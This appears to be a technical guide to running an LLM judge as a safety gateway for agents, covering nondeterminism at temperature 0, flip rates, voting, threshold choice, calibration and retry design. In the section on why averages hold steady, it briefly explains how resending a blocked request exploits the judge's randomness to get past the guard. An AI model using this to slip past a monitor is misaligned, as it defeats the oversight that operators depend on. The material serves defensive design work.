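*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, tested two models at temperature 0 with sets of 20 identical calls. When the calls ran one at a time, all 20 completions in every set were identical. When other traffic ran alongside, 4 of 12 sets contained differing completions.

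Caching can have a similar effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names batching and the cache as reasons SGLang, a widely used serving engine, is not deterministic at temperature 0. The cache saves work when several prompts begin with the same text, as a guard's prompts usually do, since each one opens with the policy.

### How a rounding error changes a label

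Most rounding differences have no effect because one token leads by a wide margin. Suppose that, when the judge reaches the number in `risk`, its score *z* is 9.0 for "72" and 6.0 for "68". A rounding difference of 0.01 doesn't change which token it picks. If the scores are 9.000 and 8.995, the same difference can put "68" ahead, and the gateway allows a request it would otherwise have blocked. Both probabilities stay close to 50%, but at temperature 0 the judge always picks the token with the higher score, however small the lead.

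Replies can also diverge long before they reach the score. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A judge that gives its reason before its verdict can diverge in the same way, and the score then follows from a different explanation.

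Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how often such differences change the final answer. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming at temperature 0, and a program graded each answer as right or wrong. Restarting the server changed the wording of 24.56% of the answers but the grades of only 1.38%. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 1.72% of the grades. In one case, the model correctly answered 26 to a word problem in three runs. With caching turned on, it added one word partway through its working and answered 13.

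The flips were concentrated in answers where the choice between tokens was close. Rane ranked the answers by how far the top token led the runner-up in the closest parts of the text. The 10% with the narrowest leads had 70% of the flips caused by features, such as caching, that should not change the output. Longer answers are probably more prone to flips too. These features flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of the grades on long mathematical derivations, but at most 0.41% on general-knowledge questions, which needed much shorter answers. The mathematics was also harder, but the difference is another argument for keeping `reason` short.

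Near-ties also explain why safety judges' verdicts vary. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges that had to pick the safer of two answers sometimes picked differently when the same comparison was repeated at temperature 0. The paper traces this to nearly equal scores for the two choices and suggests that it may not be a fault, because the answers may be about equally safe. That is reasonable when a researcher compares answers, but a gateway has to block or allow each request, so a near-tie can still make it block one request and allow an identical one.

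### Changes behind an unchanged model name

A provider can also change the model, or the software and hardware that serve it, without telling anyone. Customers have trouble proving this because they see only the replies, which vary even when nothing has changed.

One of Rane's tests suggests what a silent change could do. It kept the model the same and changed only how the server stored intermediate results, using 8 bits per number instead of 16, which providers have good reason to do because it saves memory. This change flipped 3.36% of the grades, about twice as many as reordering the questions did. Compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so accuracy stayed almost the same, and checking accuracy alone would have missed the change. The test used one small model on a single consumer graphics card, so the percentages may not apply to a large hosted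 judge.

### What seeds, pinned versions and batch-invariant kernels fix

A seed is the starting number for the random draws, so the same seed should give the same draws. It does not fix the model's probabilities, and if those change slightly, the same draw can produce a different token. Some providers also promise only a best effort at repeatable output. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers re-sent byte-identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1. None of the four pairs of replies matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on a server the researchers controlled. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the hosted service may have discarded the seed without reporting it, but a developer should still test a seed before relying on it.

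A pinned version is a model name that always refers to the same model. OpenAI's dated names work this way, and Anthropic describes `claude-opus-5` as a fixed ID even though it has no date. Pinning takes no work until the provider retires the version and the operators have to test a new one. It prevents the provider from replacing the model unexpectedly, but it has no effect on batching and may not cover changes in hardware or numerical precision. Some providers return a `system_fingerprint` that identifies the serving configuration, and logging it can reveal such changes. The hosted model in the seed test did not return one.

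A kernel is a small program that does arithmetic on a GPU. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the rounding doesn't change. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In Rane's test, restarts, reordering and seven serving features no longer changed any token in the 3,380 answers. The 8-bit storage still flipped 3.91% of the grades, because a fixed order of additions doesn't prevent differences caused by a change in precision.

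The kernels slow the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the time to produce 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better kernel for one of the operations. Rane measured a slowdown of only about 4% in 2026, though with a different model and different hardware. At 4%, turning the kernels on is probably worthwhile for anyone who runs a judge on their own server. Customers of a hosted model can use them only if the provider offers them.

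If "72" is more likely than "68" by only a rounding error, batch-invariant kernels make "72" win every time, but an extra comma in the message could still reverse the result. The kernels do let operators reproduce a verdict when a customer complains about it.

### The flip rate of a single item

Suppose the gateway blocks an item with probability *p* and the calls are independent. Two calls disagree when one blocks the item and the other allows it. This can happen in two orders, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

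| Probability of a block | Flip rate between two calls | Share of calls with the less common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% |

The flip rate is highest when the judge blocks a request 50% of the time, and it falls towards zero as the block rate approaches 0% or 100%. Even if a judge blocks a harmless request only one time in ten, two calls on that request will disagree almost one time in five.

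A short test can easily miss this. If *p* is 10%, the chance that ten calls all allow the request is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that an item is stable.

The last column of the table matters because some studies use "flip rate" for the share of calls that go against the majority. The two measures are equal at 0% and 50%, but this share is lower in between.

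### What repeated calls have shown

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the majority. Two calls on the same task would therefore disagree between 13.6% and 23.5% of the time, depending on how the instability is spread over the tasks. The paper's estimate that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run is too low given its own data.

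The minority share varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but for each model the share exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. The highest was 56%, which could be above 50% only because the judge could also declare a tie. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These figures probably overstate how much a guard's verdicts would vary at random. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to rank. The order of the answers also changed at random between trials, so the calls were not identical. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever answer came first, which may explain some of the flips.

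The same study used scores from 1 to 10, which are closer to the gateway's `risk`. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If that carried over to a scale of 0 to 100, it would be about 6 points, enough to move a typical score of 72 below the threshold on many calls.

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested five models on real questions and answers from a company's chatbot. Each model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, in ten runs at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a few answers an accuracy of 1 on some runs and 0 on others. At temperature 0, its variation almost disappeared. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became steadier, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 1. Some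 of the variation may come from the program that read the replies, since Lau reports that badly formatted replies led to miscalculated scores.

Neither study measured policy verdicts. Choosing the better of two good answers, or deciding how complete an answer is, depends more on taste than deciding whether a message requests another customer's data. Tamba's pass/fail safety verdicts are closer to a guard's work, but the published figures are for borderline items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies of repeated judging and reports a wider range. Judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The gateway's own flip rate will depend mostly on how many of its requests are borderline, and its operators can't learn that from a published average.

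### Why averages hold steady while verdicts flip

Several studies have found that repetition or a higher temperature makes little difference. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a judge score replies written at seven levels of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The correlation between the level and the judge's average score stayed at about 0.88 at three temperatures, but the variance of repeated scores for a single reply grew roughly tenfold.

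In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. When it had no model solution, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197, and the paper concludes that temperature is not a meaningful source of variance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, whose inconsistency within pairs of answers stayed at 0.378 or 0.379 on the harder test set from temperature 0.1 to 0.9. Lau's average scores were also broadly the same at both temperatures.

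These results are consistent with the studies that found flips. If a judge blocks an item with probability *p* on each call, the chance of a block followed by an allow is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as the chance of an allow followed by a block. Flips in the two directions therefore tend to cancel out as long as nothing has changed.

Suppose 1,000 of the gateway's requests in a day are boundary items with a 50% chance of a block. The gateway blocks about 500 of them. If it judged the same requests again, about 250 would go from blocked to allowed and about 250 from allowed to blocked. Half of the verdicts would change, but the total number of blocks would typically change by only about 20, which is too few to notice on a chart of all 100,000 requests.

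*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found this pattern in real data on whether models refused a request. Repeating a run at temperature 0 flipped between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts, but the flips nearly cancelled out, so the difference in refusal rates that the study was measuring moved by at most 0.010.

A researcher comparing the safety of two models can average many verdicts, but a guard acts on each verdict as it arrives. If the judge happens to allow a file deletion it should have blocked, correctly blocking another request doesn't restore the file.

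Users can also resend a blocked request. Suppose the gateway blocks a forbidden request 90% of the time. If the calls are independent, someone who sends it three times has a 27% chance of getting it through, and someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance. The gateway could store its verdict and reuse it when the same text comes back, but changing one word would trigger a new call. Taking a majority vote over several calls would make this request less likely to get through, but it wouldn't change the odds for a request that the judge blocks exactly half the time.

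## Setting a threshold that tolerates variation in scores

Suppose a borderline request to the gateway has an average risk score of 67 over many calls, with a standard deviation of 4. If the scores follow a normal distribution and can take any value, the threshold of 70 is 0.75 standard deviations above the average, and a single call has a 0.23 probability of blocking the request. Two calls then disagree 35% of the time, by the flip-rate formula.

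### What voting and averaging can fix

The gateway could call the judge three times and go by the majority. It would then block only if at least two of the scores were 70 or more, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 0.13, where *p* is the probability that a single score is 70 or more. It could instead average the three scores, which reduces the standard deviation from 4 to 4/√3, or about 2.3. The threshold of 70 is then about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of a block falls to 0.10.

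| Rule | Probability of a block | Chance that two runs of the rule disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 23% | 35% |
| Majority of three | 13% | 23% |
| Average of three | 10% | 18% |
| Majority of nine | 3% | 6% |
| Average of nine | 1% | 2% |

Averaging does better here because it uses each score's distance from 70, while a vote uses only which side of 70 each score falls on. But a single outlying score affects a vote less. If the judge scores a clear violation 82, 85 and 5, the average is 57 and the gateway allows the request, while a vote blocks it.

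Repeating the call reduces noise but not bias, because both methods settle on the judge's usual answer, whether or not it is right. For the request in the table, averaging nine calls cuts the chance of a block from 23% to 1%. That is an improvement if the request is harmless, but if it breaks the policy, the judge becomes much less likely to catch it.

In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B grade answers ten times at each of several temperatures. Its consistency score fell from 0.98 at temperature 0.01 to 0.74 at temperature 3, but its agreement with human graders hardly moved, from 0.51 to 0.49.

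Extra votes add accuracy only if the judge's errors vary from call to call. A judge that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would be right 78% of the time by a majority of three. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that real errors are far from independent. They had judges pick the better answer in each of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, repeating the calls at temperature 0.7. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's, where 1 means that the votes on a pair are all right or all wrong. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so a second judge from another company may share the first one's mistakes.

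To find a bias, the operators need pairs of slightly different requests rather than repeats of the same one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the issue unchanged, and it should change after a small edit that alters the issue. At the gateway, replacing "sister" with "brother" should make no difference, while asking for the address on the customer's own account should lower the score.

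### Why a risk of 82 is not an 82% chance

Judges tend to reuse a few scores, whereas the calculation above treats the score as continuous. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer quiz questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

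Confidence in a quiz answer differs from a policy risk score, but LLM judges also reuse a few scores when they grade other people's work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. On the 15 cross-graded answers, it gave only 3.5 and 7.5. Its written analyses were coherent, so the problem was in converting them to scores.

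The earlier calculation can be wrong if scores cluster on a few numbers. Suppose the judge scores the borderline request 60 on 15% of calls, 65 on 35%, 70 on 45% and 75 on 5%. The average is still 67 and the standard deviation still 4, but the gateway blocks the request on half of all calls instead of 23%. Raising the threshold from 70 to 71 cuts that to 5%, while lowering it to 66 changes nothing. Taking the majority verdict of three calls would still block the request half the time. Averaging three scores would block it only 18% of the time, because an average can fall between these scores. The operators should therefore count how many requests received each score before moving a threshold.

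Asking the judge to score on a finer scale does not solve the problem. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, had nine models answer yes/no questions and state their confidence. The stated confidence separated the two classes well, but the models used a median of only six distinct levels, so an operator has about six thresholds to choose from. When the models were asked for three decimals, their scores separated the classes less well in all six cases tested.

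The range of the scale also affects the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0 to 5 scale. In a separate test with an unusual scale of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 58.5% of the answers 7.0, which converts to 80, whereas it mostly gave full marks on the 0 to 5 scale.

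On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2% in mathematics. On open-ended questions, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A guard's prompt should therefore define both ends of the scale, as the gateway's does. Even then, a threshold of 70 out of 100 may not produce the same verdicts as 3.5 out of 5.

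A score is calibrated if it matches how often violations occur, so that 82% of the requests scoring 82 break the policy. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping predictions by stated confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the lowest average error of any guard model was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses, and the models were mostly too confident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an error of 8.75 points for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. In the same paper, Qwen3Guard, one of the best classifiers tested, gave wrong answers with more than 90% confidence much more often than LLaDA-Guard did.

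Even good calibration depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a score of 70 means a 70% chance of a violation on a test set where 40% of the items are violations. The score raises the odds of a violation from 40:60 to 70:30, a factor of 3.5. At the gateway, where 1% of requests are violations, the same factor raises the odds from 1:99 to 3.5:99, or a chance of about 3%.

### Labels, token probabilities and extra calls

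Four remedies make the guard depend less on a single written number.

| Remedy | Extra cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a label instead of a score | None | It hides close calls and leaves no threshold to adjust |
| Read the probability of the label token | None, if the provider exposes it | The probabilities bunch near 0 and 1 |
| Repeat calls only near the threshold | Two more calls for some requests | The judge repeats its bias |
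| Send a middle band to a person or a stronger judge | Review time, or a dearer call | Confident mistakes never reach the reviewer |

Labels avoid the clustering of numbers, but judges still apply them differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges classified the same queries about regulated advice and automated decisions as safe, dual-use or unsafe. Llama 3.3 70B called 81% of them safe, compared with 13% for Gemma 3 27B. A guard that sent every "dual-use" query to a person would have sent 14% of the queries with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 59% with Gemma.

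To use token probabilities, the program asks for "block" or "allow" and reads the probability the model gave each word. A judge will usually write "block" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, but the program can tell the two cases apart from a single call. Sun and colleagues could get these probabilities from only two of their nine models, and for those two, between 65% and 94% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99. They spread the values out by dividing the model's token scores by a constant fitted to labelled items. This makes the probabilities easier to read and threshold, but it keeps the items in the same order, so the judge gets no better at telling violations from harmless requests. The method also suits a judge that gives its label first, because once the judge has written a reason, the probability probably reflects little more than whether the label fits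 that reason.

The same idea works for numerical scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If the judge gives "72" a probability of 60% and "68" a probability of 40%, the result is 70.4. If the other 40% were on "15", the result would be 49.2, although the most likely score would still be 72. The program gets these probabilities from one call, whereas repeated calls would only estimate them.

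Extra calls on every request aren't worth making. Sun and colleagues also combined ten differently worded calls, using weights learned from labelled items. The combination separated the classes better than one written score in only 9 of 25 comparisons, mostly with weak models, and it sometimes made accurate models worse. It makes more sense to accept the first score when it is far from the threshold, and to make two more calls and average all three scores when it is close. This achieves little at temperature 0, because the judge will mostly return the same score.

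### How many requests land in the middle band

The review load depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the gateway's 99,000 harmless requests a day have an average risk score of 30 with a standard deviation of 20, and its 1,000 violations average 85 with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that both sets of scores are normally distributed, a simplification that ignores clustering and the ends of the scale. The gateway blocks requests that score above the band, allows those below it, and sends those inside it for review.

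| Middle band | Requests to review per day | Violations among them | Harmless requests blocked without review | Violations allowed without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold 70 | 0 | 0 | 2,252 | 67 |
| 65 to 75 | 2,892 | 136 | 1,210 | 23 |
| 60 to 80 | 6,301 | 302 | 615 | 6 |

The wider band would prevent most of the mistakes if the reviewers always decided correctly. But at one minute per request, the reviews would take 105 hours of work a day, and about 95% of the reviewed requests would be harmless. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading closely. Customers would also have to wait, which is acceptable before an agent deletes files but not in a support chat.

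Sending requests in the same band to a stronger judge adds 6,301 calls a day, or 6.3%. Calling the original judge twice more for each of them adds 12,602, compared with 200,000 if the gateway did this for every request. A stronger judge can correct some of the bias that repetition leaves in place, although it may share some of the original judge's errors.

Because scores cluster at certain values, moving an edge of the band slightly can have as large an effect as moving the threshold. If the judge scores 2,000 requests a day at exactly 80, extending the band to include 80 adds 2,000 requests to the daily review load. An edge at 78 is safer if the judge never gives a score of 77, 78 or 79. The band won't catch a violation that the judge scores 15, so the operators also need to review a random sample of requests from outside it.

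### Why repeating only the blocked calls weakens the rule

After complaints about false blocks, a developer may have the judge recheck blocked requests only. If the gateway calls the judge up to three times and lets the request through as soon as one call allows it, an item that the judge blocks 70% of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, compared with 0.30 for a single call. These automatic retries help every customer's requests get through in the same way that repeatedly resending a request helps an attacker.

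A majority rule doesn't fully solve this if the gateway still makes extra calls only after a block. The same item passes on the first call 30% of the time, and in another 6% of cases the first call blocks it but the next two both pass it, for a total of 36%. If the gateway always takes three votes, the item passes only 22% of the time. The gateway should therefore repeat calls for scores on both sides of the threshold, and fix the number of calls in advance instead of stopping as soon as one call passes the item.

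Repeating only the allowed calls makes the rule stricter. If one block out of three is enough, a harmless request that the judge blocks 10% of the time gets blocked 27% of the time. That may be sensible before an irreversible action, but the operators should count the extra false blocks when they choose the threshold.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled items

The operators first collect requests from their own traffic and have people label each one under the written policy. They run the whole guard on these requests, including any repeated calls, and calculate the share of violations it misses and the share of harmless requests it blocks at each possible threshold. Multiplying these shares by the gateway's 1,000 violations and 99,000 harmless requests a day, respectively, gives the daily numbers of misses and false blocks. The operators then decide how many false blocks are as bad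 as one miss.

The table below uses the same assumed scores as the middle band. Its last three columns give the weighted total of daily errors, with each false block counted as 1.

| Threshold | Missed violations | Harmless requests blocked | Cost if a miss counts as 5 | Cost if a miss counts as 20 | Cost if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 6,614 | 6,644 | 6,734 | 7,214 |
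| 65 | 23 | 3,966 | 4,081 | 4,426 | **6,266** |
| 70 | 67 | 2,252 | 2,587 | **3,592** | 8,952 |
| 75 | 159 | 1,210 | **2,005** | 4,390 | 17,110 |
| 80 | 309 | 615 | 2,160 | 6,795 | 31,515 |

Of these five thresholds, 70 is best if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false block, but 65 is better if a miss is 100 times as bad, and 75 is better if it is 5 times as bad. A company may reasonably set a separate threshold for each rule, such as a low one for requests that expose personal data and a higher one for rude language.

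With a calibrated probability, the operators could skip the table. Blocking is worthwhile when the chance of a violation exceeds the harm of a false block divided by the combined harm of a false block and a missed violation. If a missed violation is 20 times as bad as a false block, that threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Under the assumed scores, a request that scores exactly 70 breaks the policy slightly less than 5% of the time, so 70 is about the right place to start blocking.

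Many published thresholds maximise F1, which combines the share of blocks that were right with the share of violations caught. The customary threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice even by that measure. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their best F1 at about 0.1. F1 also ignores how much harm a missed violation does, and that the main model may refuse some harmful requests by itself. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) warns that the threshold with the best F1 may not give the fewest harmful answers for an acceptable number of refusals.

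The labelled items need to include hard cases. In the same tests, few harmful requests from AdvBench, a common benchmark, got an answer at any threshold in a wide range. The guard gave lower scores to harmful prompts from XSTest, and the number answered rose sharply with the threshold. Operators who tested only on AdvBench would have thought the threshold hardly mattered.

A threshold set on items borrowed from elsewhere can be far off. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for seven models that judge images and text, aiming to flag 5% of safe items. The rate was about 6% on new items from the same benchmark, but 16% to 17% on another benchmark. Calibrating the scores first did not help, as the rate was then 17% to 20%. For the gateway, a rate of 17% instead of 5% would mean blocking nearly 17,000 harmless requests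 a day instead of about 5,000.

### Why a new model, prompt or policy needs a new threshold

A threshold is specific to the combination of model, prompt and policy that produced the scores. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of judgments. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the largest raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on a set of tricky pairs, but on PandaLM, a broader set, accuracy went from 77.9% to 76.9%. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next never made a reliable difference. They argue that when results change with a new judge, the judge may be more capable or biased in a different way, or the program may be reading its replies differently. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of their judges chose between two answers, so the study doesn't show how much a threshold has to change.

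Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of a judge rate the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The two GPT versions disagreed at the decision boundary on 33% of the proposals. Zhang and Yang then used a small set of proposals to map one version's scores onto the other's without changing their order, which reduced the disagreement to 19%.

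If a new judge scored every request at the gateway five points higher, a threshold of 70 would act like the old 65 and block 3,966 harmless requests a day instead of 2,252. Raising the threshold to 75 would bring the number back to 2,252. Moving the threshold can't fix some other changes. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the order of the items changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different and specific justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread, and the same model gave varied scores to code reviews, so a judge can fail with one prompt or one kind of content and work with another.

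Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of a judge before use, with about 200 calls on a few dozen items, including clearly good and clearly flawed ones. If more than half of the scores share one value, the operators should not use the judge. If the ranking of the items has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same judge, the old scores don't predict the new ones, and a guard's operators would have to choose the threshold again from labelled items. If only the general level of the scores has changed, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact limits after seeing some of their data, and a small set can understate the problem. For GPT-5.5, disagreement at the boundary was 12.5% on their 48 test items, against 33% in the larger pool.

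*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises rechecking a judge's calibration whenever the provider updates the model. Operators need to do the same after editing the prompt. A policy change may also make some of the labels wrong. If the company decides that customers may ask for a relative's address with that relative's consent, someone has to relabel those requests before the operators choose the threshold again.

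## Timeouts, retries and backup judges

The gateway can't apply a threshold until the judge returns a score, and customers won't wait indefinitely. Its operators should first decide how long a request can wait in total, then divide that time among the calls to the judge. With a 10-second limit, for example, the gateway could make three attempts of up to 3 seconds each, with pauses of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds between them. These take up to 9.6 seconds, leaving 0.4 seconds for building the prompt and reading the reply.

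All the attempts have to share one deadline. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, recommends setting the deadline when a request arrives and passing on whatever time is left. In its example, a server with 30 seconds to answer uses 7 before it calls a second server, which gets the remaining 23. If a request to the gateway spends 2 seconds in a queue before the first call to the judge, the third attempt should get 1.4 seconds instead of 3, because after that nobody is waiting for the verdict.

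### Setting the timeout from measured latency

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives a simple method for choosing a timeout. Operators decide what share of calls that would have succeeded they are willing to cut off, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout at the matching percentile of measured response times, here the 99.9th. A timeout at the 95th percentile leaves one call in twenty without a verdict, or 5,000 failed first attempts a day at the gateway. PolicyGuard allows 10 seconds, about four times its 95th-percentile response time.

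Operators should take these measurements at the gateway, because calls to a hosted judge usually cross the internet and the timeout must include network delay. Opening a connection also takes time. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, and some of its calls failed after every new release because the timer included setting up a secure connection. Its engineers fixed this by opening the connections before the server accepted traffic. The gateway can likewise open its connection to the judge early, using the test request it sends after a schema change.

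If slow calls were independent, three attempts with a timeout at the 95th percentile would leave 0.05³ of requests without a verdict, or about 12 a day. But Google warns that short deadlines can make expensive requests fail every time. A judge may take 5 seconds on a very long message no matter how many times the gateway sends it.

Dividing the time unevenly between attempts can therefore help. Suppose 1% of calls hang because of a lost connection, and a separate 1% of requests need 5 seconds on every call. A single 10-second attempt loses the calls that hang, about 1,000 a day. Three 3-second attempts recover nearly all of those but lose every slow request, also about 1,000 a day. A 3-second attempt, followed by a 0.2-second pause and a 6.8-second attempt, loses only about 20 a day.

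### Which failures merit another call

A retry makes sense when the next call has a reasonable chance of succeeding. AWS client libraries retry only errors that are plausibly temporary, such as a dropped connection. Google advises against retrying permanent errors.

| Failure | Call the same judge again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or dropped connection | Yes | One server or connection may have been slow |
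| Rate limit (error 429) or overload (503) | Yes, after a pause | Capacity may return |
| Internal server error (500) | Once | It may be a passing fault or a bug that recurs |
| Malformed reply | Once or twice | Another reply may parse |
| Reply cut off by the token limit | Only with a higher limit | The same limit will probably cut it off again |
| Refusal | Once at most | The content that caused it hasn't changed |
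| Bad credentials or an invalid request | No | The same request will fail again |

Bad credentials affect every request, so the gateway should also alert an operator when it detects them. When a provider rate-limits a request, it may state how long to wait in a `Retry-After` header, which DZone's *Why retries are more dangerous than failures* urges developers to respect. If the header specifies 30 seconds and the customer can wait only 10, the gateway should give up on that judge immediately.

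The retry loop should contain only the call to the judge, which can be repeated without changing anything in the outside world. If a developer also puts the action under review inside the loop, a timeout after the agent has sent an email may make it send the email twice.

Retrying malformed replies can also shift the verdicts. Suppose 70% of a judge's replies to a certain request say to block it, but half of those fail to parse because they quote the message, while replies that allow the request always parse. Of every 100 replies, the gateway can read 35 blocks and 30 allows. If it retries until it gets a readable reply, it blocks the request only 54% of the time. Constrained decoding removes most of this bias by making both kinds of reply readable.

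### Requests that fail every time

Retries are less effective when some requests produce a malformed reply every time. Suppose 10% of calls return a malformed reply. If the failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so two retries nearly eliminate the problem. But suppose 4% of requests always fail, perhaps because they contain text that the judge quotes badly. For the overall rate to be 10%, the remaining 96% of requests must each fail on 6.25% of calls. After three attempts, the share of requests without a readable reply is then 4% plus 96% × 0.0625³, or about 4.0%.

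| Attempts | Unreadable requests per day if failures are independent | If 4% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,375 |
| 3 | 100 | 4,023 |

In the right-hand column, the third attempt takes 4,375 extra calls a day and rescues about 350 requests. The operators can find out which column describes their judge by resending a few hundred failed requests several times each. If the same requests keep failing, the second attempt should differ from the first, for example by using constrained decoding.

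### When retries make an outage worse

Retries work well against rare failures, but they add traffic to a service that is already overloaded. Google describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later along with the next 10,100, so it rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Once the service is rejecting almost everything, retries raise its load to just under three times normal, even with a limit of three attempts per request.

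Google's *Handling Overload*, from the same book, describes a limit under which each client stops retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests. This keeps the total load at about 1.1 times the normal level. The gateway would need a separate limit for malformed replies. In the example above, it makes 14,375 retries a day for those alone, or 12.6% of all its calls, so a shared limit of 10% would leave no retries for a brief outage.

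The pauses between attempts, called backoff, usually double each time, here from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. If a thousand clients fail together and all wait 0.2 seconds, they return together and may overload the service again. Random delay, or jitter, spreads them out. With full jitter, each client waits a random time between zero and the planned pause, so the gateway's attempts still fit into 9.6 seconds. tianpan.co's *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026) recounts simulations by AWS in which full jitter gave the best combination of server load and completion time. Backoff without jitter did so badly that its results had to be removed from the comparison charts. If the overload lasts a minute, backoff can't do much within a 10-second budget. It is more useful for checks that run after the fact, which can wait.

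Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If a customer's app, the gateway and the gateway's client library each try three times, one message can cause 27 calls to the judge. In Amazon's example, retries in five layers multiply the load by 243. This can easily happen with language models because several providers' client libraries already retry and, according to tianpan.co, teams add their own retry loop on top. Google's rule is that only the layer directly above the failing service should retry. Here that layer is the gateway, so its developers should turn off retries in the client library, as LiteLLM does for its judge calls.

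### Circuit breakers, concurrency limits and duplicate calls

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the program counts recent failures and opens the circuit when they pass a limit within a set period. Calls then fail immediately, so customers don't wait 9.6 seconds for a call that fails. The breaker later tests whether the service has recovered, after 5 seconds by default in Microsoft's .NET library.

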